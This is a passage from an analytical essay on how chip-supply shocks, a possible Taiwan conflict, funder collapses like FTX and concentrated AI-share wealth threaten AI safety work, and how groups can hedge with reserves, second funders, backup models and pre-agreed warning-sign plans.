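| February 2026, attack on Qatar | About a third of the world's helium | Qatar was preparing to resume gas exports in late June | No visible effect by late June |

Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supplies most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, so many people expected chip shortages after Hurricane Helene hit the town in 2024. But stocks lasted until the mines reopened.

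The effects of the helium shock were harder to forecast. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, and Qatar halted helium production after Iranian strikes. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* and Chan's *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026) both predicted that chip factories would be affected within weeks. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, published in late April 2026, correctly predicted no immediate threat to production.

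Petroni and Orru explain in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, and that underground stores hold more than chipmakers need for a year. Chipmakers also have long contracts with several suppliers and make enough profit to outbid almost any other buyer. Some of the damage will outlast the war, though. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* reports that the strikes hit equipment that processes roughly 14% of Qatar's helium.

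The industry copes well with the loss of a raw material, which it can store and buy elsewhere, but worse with the loss of a factory, as happened at Naka and Austin. An advanced factory has more machines to recalibrate and fewer possible substitutes than the Renesas factory at Naka had.

TSMC has apparently never lost a month of company-wide output since it began in 1987. Zero events in about 39 years give a 95% upper limit of 7.4% a year, which is too high to be useful. A common statistical compromise treats such a record as half an event in 40 years, or about 1.3% a year. That is a reasonable starting estimate for natural disasters and accidents, but the record may be partly luck, since the 2024 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast and TSMC's main factories are in the west.

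### Export rules

Governments can cut off chip supplies even when no factory is damaged. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a maker of cheap, simple chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Honda stopped production at a car factory in Mexico that month, and China began allowing exceptions in early November. Earlier that year the United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

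Rules like these usually favour one country's labs over another's. US labs are more exposed to a Chinese ban on materials than to US limits on chip exports.

### War and blockade in Taiwan

In March 2026 ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, wrote that China's leadership did "not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". It added that Beijing had no fixed timeline for unification and preferred to achieve it without force. In late 2025 the Pentagon had written that it believed China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Both assessments could be true, because ODNI was judging China's plans and the Pentagon its capability. Some China experts called the ODNI assessment faulty, according to The Washington Times (2026).

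By October, US officials had become less worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 and more worried about one in 2028. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) quotes unnamed officials who cited purges in the Chinese military and China's wish to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One of them said, "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty" if President Lai Ching-te wins again.

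Forecasters have estimated the probability of several different events. The last column converts each estimate to a constant annual probability, so a 40% chance over about four years becomes 12% a year.

| Event | Source and date | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion before 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | Continuum Economics, mid-2026 | 5–10% | 5–10% |
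| Offensive to seize any inhabited Taiwanese territory by the end of 2027 | Polymarket, July 2026 | 13% | 9% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold, May 2026 | 32% | 10% |
| Full quarantine of shipping in 2027 or 2028 | Continuum Economics, later in 2026 | 20% | 11% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% | 12% |

The Metaculus figures come from *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) and a related question listed beside it. The Manifold price is from Mantic, a site that displays forecasts from elsewhere.

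Part of the spread comes from wording. The Polymarket invasion contract, reproduced in Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, counts an attack on any inhabited island under Taiwan's control. China could therefore trigger a payout by attacking Kinmen, a few kilometres off its coast, without damaging a chip factory. A separate Polymarket contract on a blockade excludes incidents confined to small islands, according to Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan* describes a quarantine in which China's coastguard would control shipping to Taiwan or one of its islands, possibly without provoking sanctions. Continuum Economics had earlier given a temporary quarantine a 10–15% chance.

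Interest can inflate the Polymarket price, as it can with cheap bankruptcy contracts. Here it can add about 6 cents, so the 13-cent price is compatible with a true chance of about 7%.

Timing explains more of the spread. If the chance of invasion is 10% before 2028 and 32% before 2030, then the chance of one in 2028 or 2029, if none happens earlier, is 24%, or about 13% a year. That fits what the US officials said. But the two forecasts come from different crowds six months apart, and Metaculus users may think an invasion is less likely than Manifold users do.

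Prices also move a lot on little news. Polymarket's chance of a blockade of Taiwan by June 2026 fell from 24% in mid-October 2025 to 10% at the end of December, while China was holding live-fire drills, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). No blockade happened. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023 and found that many experts thought China likely to use some kind of force within ten years, although forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

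The risk to AI labs is that TSMC stops production. This could happen even in a blockade without fighting, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about 11 days' worth of natural gas, which generates nearly half its electricity. A partial quarantine might let both gas tankers and cargo flights through. A reasonable estimate is a 3% to 5% chance that conflict stops TSMC for at least a month in 2027, and perhaps twice that in 2028. This is a judgement, since no question in the table covers it, but it is well above the rate for natural disasters.

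### A six-month halt at TSMC

Suppose TSMC makes nothing from January to June 2027 and then restarts undamaged. Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100-equivalents, multiples of an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running, because a new chip takes about three months to install.

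The difference means about 4 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also found that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, sales would reach about 10 million in the last quarter of 2026.

| Date | Running without a halt (millions) | Running with a halt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 39 | 39 |
| March 2027 | 49 | 49 |
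| June 2027 | 62 | 49 |
| September 2027 | 78 | 49 |
| December 2027 | 98 | 49 |

For the first three months, the world's AI computing power grows as usual because data centres are still installing chips they bought in late 2026. Growth then stops for about nine months. TSMC restarts in July, but a new chip needs three months or more of processing, followed by packaging and installation, so hardly any start running before 2028. The six-month halt leaves computing power at half the level it would otherwise have reached.

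These figures are rough. Unsold stock would cover a few weeks of lost supply, and worn-out chips would make the shortfall slightly worse. TSMC's factories in Arizona might keep working if the cause were local to Taiwan, but the first Nvidia wafers made there, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Labs would keep their existing service but struggle to add capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips it already uses stay available for years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of those running worldwide. If they held a quarter share going into 2027 and meant to grow 2.5 times that year, they would need about 24 million by December, or half of the world's running total.

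If TSMC suddenly failed, AI labs could get some of the computing power they needed by outbidding other users, so rents would rise. Google, which owns its chips, would suffer less. A lab short of cash would suffer most, and a company like CoreWeave could owe interest on data centres with no chips to put in them. TSMC's failure might cause several financial failures by the end of the year.

A war would be much worse than this example. *Report evaluating Taiwan's tactics* discusses whether Taiwan might wreck or sabotage its own factories, or evacuate their key staff, to keep them from China. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* mentions hints that the United States might destroy the factories. Rebuilding them would take years. *Ten More for Taiwan*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites an estimate that a conflict would cost the world $10 trillion in one year, about a tenth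 of its output. Few investors would fund a loss-making lab in those conditions.

### Would a chip shock make AI safer?

Some people who worry about advanced AI see one benefit in an invasion of Taiwan, which is that it would slow AI development. Forecasters have argued that an invasion could delay the most powerful systems by years, because TSMC makes nearly all the chips those systems need. Others answer that Samsung and Intel are not far behind and that governments would spend heavily to replace TSMC. A delay would help if safety researchers could use the extra time.

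Safety groups outside the labs rent the same chips on smaller budgets, and if rents doubled, a group with a fixed budget could run only half as many experiments. A freeze in chip supply would still leave the 49 million H100-equivalents in the example, more than twice the total sold by the end of 2025. A rich lab could therefore train a larger model than any it has now by moving chips from other work, and algorithms would continue to improve.

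The danger of conflict is the stronger objection. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's factories without an invasion, and that this would be China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage. The article therefore recommends selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Chinese companies such as Huawei buy from TSMC, so that China would lose too if the factories stopped. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours the opposite policy of keeping advanced chips away from China.

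The argument depends on how well economic dependence deters war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it relied on selling gas to Europe, which is a discouraging precedent. Selling chips to China would also strengthen the labs that compete with American ones, and might make everybody hurry. But even if selling chips is the wrong remedy, Stratechery is right that the closer one side seems to a decisive lead, the more the other gains from cutting off the chip supply.

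A war would be a poor way to gain time, because two nuclear powers could be fighting and each government would have strong reasons to put its remaining computing power to military use with less testing. An earthquake would not carry these risks, and a nine-month freeze after one might well help safety researchers, provided somebody had reserved chips for them.

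## How AI safety work can hedge against these shocks

A safety group cannot prevent a bank run or a blockade, but it can decide in advance how much exposure to accept. Most of the people who lost their funding when FTX collapsed had not done this.

### What grantees lost with the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). As FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's whole team resigned, warning in a letter that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises (Fortune, 2022).

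Korbinian Kettnaker had started a four-year PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had approved but not yet paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and left the next day. The news organisation ProPublica learned that payments due in 2023 and 2024 from another Bankman-Fried foundation were on hold, and promised its staff that it would pay for the work some other way.

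Grantees who already had their money could be asked to return it, because a bankrupt company's managers can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed. In February 2023, FTX's new managers asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said they might sue those who refused. They did not name the Future Fund in the request, but a lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen Future Fund grantees, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him.

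Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and then began turning its projects into independent organisations to make them more resilient. BERI, a charity that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had already spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million from FTX. It offered FTX's managers a large part of its remaining assets, and says they refused without naming another figure.

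Most small grantees probably never had to repay. According to court papers in the Effective Ventures settlement, discussed under *Habryka's quick takes*, suing many of the people who got FTX money through the charity would have cost more than it was worth. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the US deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, although a grantee in New Zealand noted that the limit there is six years. In mid-2025 the 12 traders in Manifold's *What percentage of FTX Future Fund grant funds will ultimately be returned* expected 26% of the money to go back, a weak estimate from so few people. For two years, though, grantees could not safely spend grant money they had already received.

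The main rescue came from Open Philanthropy, which had nothing invested in FTX. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited people to apply if they had lost FTX funding for work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement. It promised to consider the value of continuity, but warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains that with more projects competing for the same money, Open Philanthropy would have to fund a smaller share of them. Open Philanthropy also spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees change careers.

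Open Philanthropy did not expect to insure grantees against repayment claims. One commenter pointed out that insurance might have attracted lawsuits by making it worthwhile to sue grantees who have no money of their own, such as graduate students.

The funding boom before FTX's collapse made the damage worse. People had left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations on FTX money, and a few months later they were competing for roughly as much funding as there had been before FTX.

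### Where the money comes from now

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has become even more important since then. By one estimate from early 2025, it supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Its grants for technical safety research grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. In November 2025 it had three people evaluating those grants.

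Grantees can lose funding without a crash or a fraud. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient, stopped funding several areas in 2024. Those that lost funding included many Republican-leaning think tanks, researchers on whether AI systems could be sentient, and organisations linked to LessWrong. One adviser to donors has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

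A much larger source of money is coming, and it depends on the labs. TNW reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion for charity in May 2026. If they gave away 10% a year ($37 billion) and 1% of that went to AI safety, AI safety would get $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient spent on technical safety research in 2025.

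Most of the $370 billion is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March valuation. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each held a little over 1.8% of the company earlier this year, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That comes to about 10% of Anthropic, or $175 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading. The pledges are not legally binding.

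If both companies lost half their value, the $37 billion a year would fall to about $18 billion. A safety group funded this way would also have a conflict of interest, because publishing evidence of a serious flaw in Claude could lower Anthropic's share price and make the group's own donors poorer.

### Would the money vanish when people need it most?

*AI stocks could crash*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the danger to the 2022 crypto crash because many safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are probably most useful in futures where advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares probably crash in the same futures.

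Mission hedging means holding investments that pay most in the futures where a charity's money is most needed. People who favour it expect that if AI advances faster than expected, AI companies should be worth more and safety researchers should have less time, so a donor who owns AI shares would have more money when the work is urgent. Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic and funds safety research, has defended his investments partly on these grounds.

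Each side is right about some crashes, because AI shares can fall for different reasons.

| Why AI shares fall | Need for safety money |
|---|---|
| AI turns out less useful than investors hoped | Lower, because there is more time |
| Rivals sell equally good models cheaply and profits vanish | Still high, because the models keep improving |
| A lab causes a serious accident | Higher |
| War stops chip production in Taiwan | High, because governments hurry to use the chips they have |

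The case for mission hedging is strongest if most crashes are like the one in the top row. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* mentions this possibility but rejects it because the technical evidence suggests that AI will be powerful. Any crash, whatever its cause, would also slow AI a little by cutting investment.

A fall in AI shares does not necessarily mean that AI has become less dangerous or needs less scrutiny. In July 2026, chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and OpenAI's Hugging Face breach happened the same month. One month is not enough to tell how often the two coincide.

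### The formal case for mission hedging

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran gave the idea its first mathematical form. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, considered a foundation that wants to reduce something harmful, such as smoking. It invests its money, events then change both the value of its investments and the amount of smoking, and it spends what it has on reducing the harm. Moving a little money from investment k to investment j changes the good it can expect to do by

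E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) × Cov(U, rₘ − r₀) + Cov(U, εⱼ − εₖ)

- U is the good that one extra dollar would do, which differs between futures.
- E means the average over all futures, and Cov measures how far two things rise and fall together.
- rⱼ and rₖ are the returns on the two investments, rₘ is the return on the whole market and r₀ is the return on a safe asset.
- β measures how strongly an investment moves with the whole market, and ε is the part of its return that is specific to the company.

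The formula's first term is larger for investments with a higher average return. The β term is larger for investments that do well when the whole market does, if that is when the foundation's money is most useful. A charity that trains unemployed people would instead want investments that do well in a slump, when more people need its help.

The last part is the mission hedge. Ordinary investors spread their money widely so that no single company matters much to them. A charity that fights lung cancer has a reason to deliberately concentrate some of its money in tobacco companies, because that investment would tend to earn more when more people smoke.

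The hedge depends on an extra dollar doing more good when the problem is worse. Suppose $1 million of advertising persuades 1% of smokers to quit. It helps 10,000 people if there are a million smokers and 20,000 if there are two million, so the money does twice as much good in the worse future. If it persuaded 10,000 people to quit in either case, and each of them mattered equally, the hedge would have no value.

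Roth Tran also allowed for drawbacks a foundation might face, such as donors' objections, managers' own distaste, and any help the investment gives the company. That help is usually small when a foundation buys existing shares in a huge listed company. In one model of polluting firms, investors had to control at least 20% of the shares before avoiding a firm changed its behaviour. Buying new shares in a young private lab is different because the lab gets the money. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging suits foundations with one specific target, but would not suit a university.

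### Which assumptions matter for AI

*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* suggested applying mission hedging to AI safety. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, a 2022 analysis, tried to measure whether this would work. That depends mainly on how much the value of safety money varies with AI progress, how closely AI shares follow that progress, and how well the donor could do with a different investment.

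Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely over the next few years, and a dollar spent does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A dollar in a diversified fund grows to $1.10 either way. A dollar in AI shares becomes either $1.80 or $0.40, which also averages $1.10. The table shows the expected good from each dollar invested, at different correlations between AI shares and AI progress. A correlation of 1 means the shares always rise when progress is fast, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the shares always fall when progress is fast.

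| Investment | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Diversified fund | 2.20 |
| AI shares, correlation 1 | 2.90 |
| AI shares, correlation 0.5 | 2.55 |
| AI shares, correlation 0.2 | 2.34 |
| AI shares, correlation 0 | 2.20 |
| AI shares, correlation −1 | 1.50 |

The 2022 analysis could not measure the correlation directly, because AI companies had too short a history. Across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after removing market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The analysis treated 0.5 as the highest correlation that a carefully chosen set of AI shares could achieve.

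At a correlation of 0.2, a diversified fund would match AI shares in the table if it returned $1.17 instead of $1.10. According to the analysis, most charitable investors could get such an improvement by borrowing to invest more in a diversified fund, so mission hedging was usually the worse choice. But it looked better for investors who expected AI companies to beat the market.

These results are four years old. AI shares and AI capabilities have both risen enormously since 2022, as mission hedgers would have predicted, but one long boom is weak evidence for their view. The analysis's formula for the value of safety money was, by its own account, largely made up. Under another formula, in which donors let their wealth grow until powerful AI arrives, mission hedging came out worse with every plausible set of inputs.

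The table also assumes that a dollar does as much good in a fast-progress future whether AI shares are high or low. That assumption matters more now than it did then. If AI shares are high, other safety donors are rich too and may struggle to find good projects. If AI advances quickly but its shares crash, those donors have less money and an extra dollar does much more good, but AI shares also pay the least.

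Mission hedging is a reasonable bet for an isolated foundation that owns no AI shares and expects the correlation to be well above 0.2. But safety donors as a group already hold hundreds of billions of dollars in two AI companies, far more than anyone would choose as a hedge, so a new donor would help more by owning something else.

### A rule for preparing

Preparing for a failure is worthwhile if

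yearly probability of failure × loss avoided > yearly cost of preparing

Suppose a safety group spends $2 million a year and keeps $1 million in reserve. If it thinks work done a year later is worth 5% less, holding the reserve costs it $50,000 a year. Suppose also that if its main funder disappeared, the reserve would save it $2 million in abandoned projects, redundancy payments and rehiring. The reserve is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing the funder is above $50,000 / $2 million, or 2.5%.

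The group does not need a precise forecast to use this rule. The short record of large AI safety funders suggests a risk of about 5% a year, but it is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 25%. Someone who believes the risk is 4% and someone who believes it is 15% should both keep the reserve, so they do not have to agree on the estimate.

Better forecasts help only when they could change the decision. Suppose the group thinks a 1% risk and a 9% risk are equally likely. The reserve would lose $30,000 a year on average if the risk is 1% and gain $130,000 if it is 9%, so keeping it has an expected gain of $50,000 a year. A perfect forecast would let the group skip the reserve in the 1% case, which would raise the expected gain to $65,000. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $15,000 a year, and any real forecast is worth less.

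Whether a reserve is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as the probability of a shock. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years may value safety work 20% less if it is done a year later. The same reserve would then cost $200,000 a year and would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk of a shock were at least 10%. The group might do better to hold three months of spending instead of six, which would halve the cost and still cover the first months of a crisis, when a reserve helps most.

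### Reserves and firmer promises

A cash reserve is more versatile than preparation for a particular event because it helps with almost any shock, including ones nobody has thought of. The same cash can cover salaries after a donor fails, legal fees after a repayment claim, or higher computing rents after a chip factory stops production. If the funder has a 5% chance of failing each year and unrelated shocks of similar size add another 3%, the yearly chance of needing the reserve is about 8%.

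A reserve is less safe if all of it came from the donor who might fail. Money from FTX was a poor reserve against FTX's failure because the bankrupt company's managers might have demanded it back. A group could spend the risky donor's money first and build its reserve mostly from other donors' money, although Lightcone's experience shows that a group can still face a claim for a grant it has already spent.

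Grantees can protect themselves at almost no cost by asking for payment before hiring anyone, or for a year's money in advance. Kettnaker would have lost much less if he had started after the grant arrived. Funders can help by paying for two years at once, though they would lose some control over how grantees use the money.

### A second large funder

An adviser to large donors has argued that the AI windfall should create several funders of Coefficient's size rather than one much larger one. The adviser's reason is that with only one such funder, a programme officer's mistake can close a good charity, because nobody else is rich enough to replace the money. The adviser disclosed running a smaller fund that could gain from this.

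A grantee can greatly reduce its risk of losing everything by adding a second funder. If its only funder has a 5% yearly chance of failing, it has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget that year. If two funders with independent 5% risks each pay half, its chance of losing at least half rises to almost 10%, but its chance of losing everything falls to 0.25%. Most organisations can survive losing half their money if they have a reserve, so this is a good trade. The benefit is much smaller if both funders' wealth is in Anthropic shares, because one crash could then remove both.

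The most serious objection to having more funders is that they will fund more harmful projects. If any one funder can pay for a project, a harmful one can go ahead because the most optimistic funder misjudged it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, a harmful project might be research that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

Suppose each funder, judging independently, would approve 10% of harmful projects and 60% of good ones.

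| Number of funders | Approvals needed | Harmful projects funded | Good projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 15 | 2 | 45% | Almost 100% |

The objection is correct if funders act alone. But five funders who ask for a second opinion on risky projects would do better than a single funder on both counts. With 15 funders, one second opinion would not be enough. The adviser made a similar point and added that a lone funder has no peer who could talk it out of a mistake. Funders often hire people with similar views, so their judgments would not be independent, and both the gains and the dangers would be smaller than in the table.

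New funders would also be hard to set up. By one recent count, only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants, so a new funder would probably hire its evaluators away from existing funders. Its early grants would be worse than Coefficient's. New donors could start more easily by expanding funds that already exist. Coefficient has said that projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal safety grants, partly because its position prevents it from funding some kinds of work well.

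### Selling shares early, and hedging in markets

In April 2026 Anthropic let its staff sell some of their shares, but they sold fewer than buyers wanted. The company's value more than quadrupled between February and November, so staff who kept their shares did very well. Keeping money meant for charity in one company's shares was still dangerous. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 US stocks since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt, and that the most common result was a total loss.

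A donor who holds AI shares can hedge by selling only enough to cover promised grants. Suppose they have promised $20 million over the next two years, and expect AI shares to return 10% a year and government bonds 5%. Moving $20 million into bonds costs $1 million a year in expected returns. If the shares fell by 70%, the donor would be $14 million short. The 10% expected return already allows for such crashes, so the only benefit of bonds is preventing the extra harm from cancelled grants. If each cancelled dollar also wastes a dollar's worth of half-finished work, that harm is $14 million, and selling is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a crash is above about 7%. Meta's shares fell almost as much in 2022, so a 7% chance is plausible for a single company.

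Staff often cannot sell their shares for months after a listing, but they can usually still pledge to donate less than the shares are worth on paper. Those who are free to sell can give shares to a charity, which in the United States can normally sell them without paying tax on the gain. An outright gift also removes the risk that the donor will change their mind.

A group that cannot sell its donors' shares could bet against those shares. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a biotech share that will be worth $80 to $120 if one party wins an election and $60 to $100 if a second party wins. An investor who owns the share and bets $10 at even odds on the second party ends up with $70 to $110 whoever wins. A charity whose donors own OpenAI shares could similarly buy contracts that pay if OpenAI fails.

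Prediction markets are too small for hedging against these shocks. To receive $2 million if OpenAI went bankrupt in 2026, a charity would have had to spend about $58,000 on Polymarket in May, almost 30 times what was available there. Two people from Manifold have announced an exchange called MNX for contracts on AI, including one on how well the best model will do on a set of tests by the end of the year. If it attracts large traders, hedging could become practical.

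Put options on listed companies are easier to buy, but protection on a share as volatile as an AI company's could easily cost 10% of the insured amount each year. At that price, the options would break even on average only if the risk of losing everything were above 10% a year. Companies also commonly forbid staff to bet against the company's shares. Nearly all safety groups would hedge better by spending less and holding some cash than by buying any contract.

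### Research that can survive the loss of a lab

Researchers can lose access to a model without any lab failing. One team could not finish a randomised trial of an AI treatment for mental health because its model was retired halfway through data collection. The government order that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026 would have had the same effect on a study that relied on the model and had a deadline in that period.

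The cheapest protection is to save every prompt and answer and to write software that can send the same questions to another lab's model. Repeating the main experiment on a second lab's model costs more. If this adds $30,000 to a study and would save $500,000 of work, it is worth the money when the yearly chance of losing the first model is above 6%. One worldwide shutdown in 40 lab-years is a rate of only 2.5% a year, but labs also routinely retire old models, so the chance of losing a particular version is much higher. The second model also helps show whether a finding applies to AI models in general, which is useful even if nothing fails.

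Researchers can also download a model whose weights are public. No company or government can easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, so they are poor substitutes when studying the newest dangers, and running a large one still requires rented chips.

Some shocks, such as a halt at TSMC, would hit every lab at once. A safety group that depends on big experiments could hedge against them by renting computing power a year ahead, at normal prices. For a group that spends $400,000 a year on computing, this would save $400,000 if rents doubled. With a 5% yearly chance of such a halt, the longer contract is worth at most $20,000 extra.

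### Wind-down plans for labs

Labs could make their own failure less harmful by planning for it. The largest US banks must file plans, often called living wills, that describe how regulators could close them in an orderly way. A lab's plan could name the people who would guard the model weights, set aside money to pay them, and list the safety conditions any buyer should accept. It could also explain how to keep the service running for a month or two while customers move elsewhere.

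Suppose the plan costs $5 million a year, and the lab has a 1% yearly chance of failing, the low end of the estimate for a typical lab. The plan is worthwhile if it would avoid more than $500 million of harm when the lab fails. A theft of frontier weights could do much more harm than that. But most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a lab's managers have too little reason to pay for the plan. Legislators could require such a plan, and investors or large customers could ask for one before signing a contract.

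A lab can easily write a bad plan for its own failure. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, three months before depositors ran, and regulators still had to improvise over a weekend. A lab's plan would be more useful if the lab practised it once a year, for example by checking that the people it names could secure the weights without help from the rest of the staff. Setting aside money to carry out the plan is also hard, because creditors of a bankrupt company will try to claim it.

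### Plans that start with a warning sign

Some preparations cost too much to keep up every year but make sense when danger rises. Suppose a measure costs $100,000 and would save $2 million, so it needs a risk above 5%, and the normal risk is 2%. Now suppose that a warning sign appears in one year out of ten, and that it comes before 60% of failures. In a year with the sign, the risk is

0.6 × 2% / 10% = 12%

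and the measure is clearly worthwhile. In other years it is 0.9%. A group that acts only after the sign spends $10,000 a year on average and saves an expected $24,000. A group that acts every year spends $100,000 to save an expected $40,000.

The figures for the warning sign are guesses, but the method works with any others. It needs a sign that arrives early enough to act on and a group that has already agreed what to do. The forecaster who lowered the odds of a loss at FTX had good evidence of risk but then found reasons to worry less, which a written rule makes harder.

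| Warning sign | Action agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| A donor pays late, or a former colleague makes a specific complaint about its money | Stop hiring against promised grants, keep recent payments unspent and call a lawyer |
| A lab fails to raise the money it sought | Export data and run the main tests on another lab's model |
| A government gives a lab a public deadline | Switch to the backup model for a day before the deadline |
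| China starts to inspect or block ships bound for Taiwan | Reserve a year of computing power at once |

The last of these could work even after the crisis had begun, because the supply of computing power would keep growing for about three months. A group that acted in the first week might still find capacity at an affordable price.

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank had about a day to react, so no warning sign would have helped them much. When a failure is that fast, only what a safety group arranged beforehand can protect it. For example, it can keep money for next month's salaries at a second bank, which costs almost nothing.

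Policy groups can also prepare for a crash. Some opponents of AI development expect AI companies to briefly lose political influence in a slump, which would make it easier to pass laws that their lobbyists had blocked. But the public might also conclude that powerful AI was never coming and lose interest in restraining it. Either way, a crisis may leave only days to act, so it would help to have bills drafted beforehand. A lawyer could write one in a few weeks that would hold the buyer of a bankrupt lab's weights to the lab's security standards.
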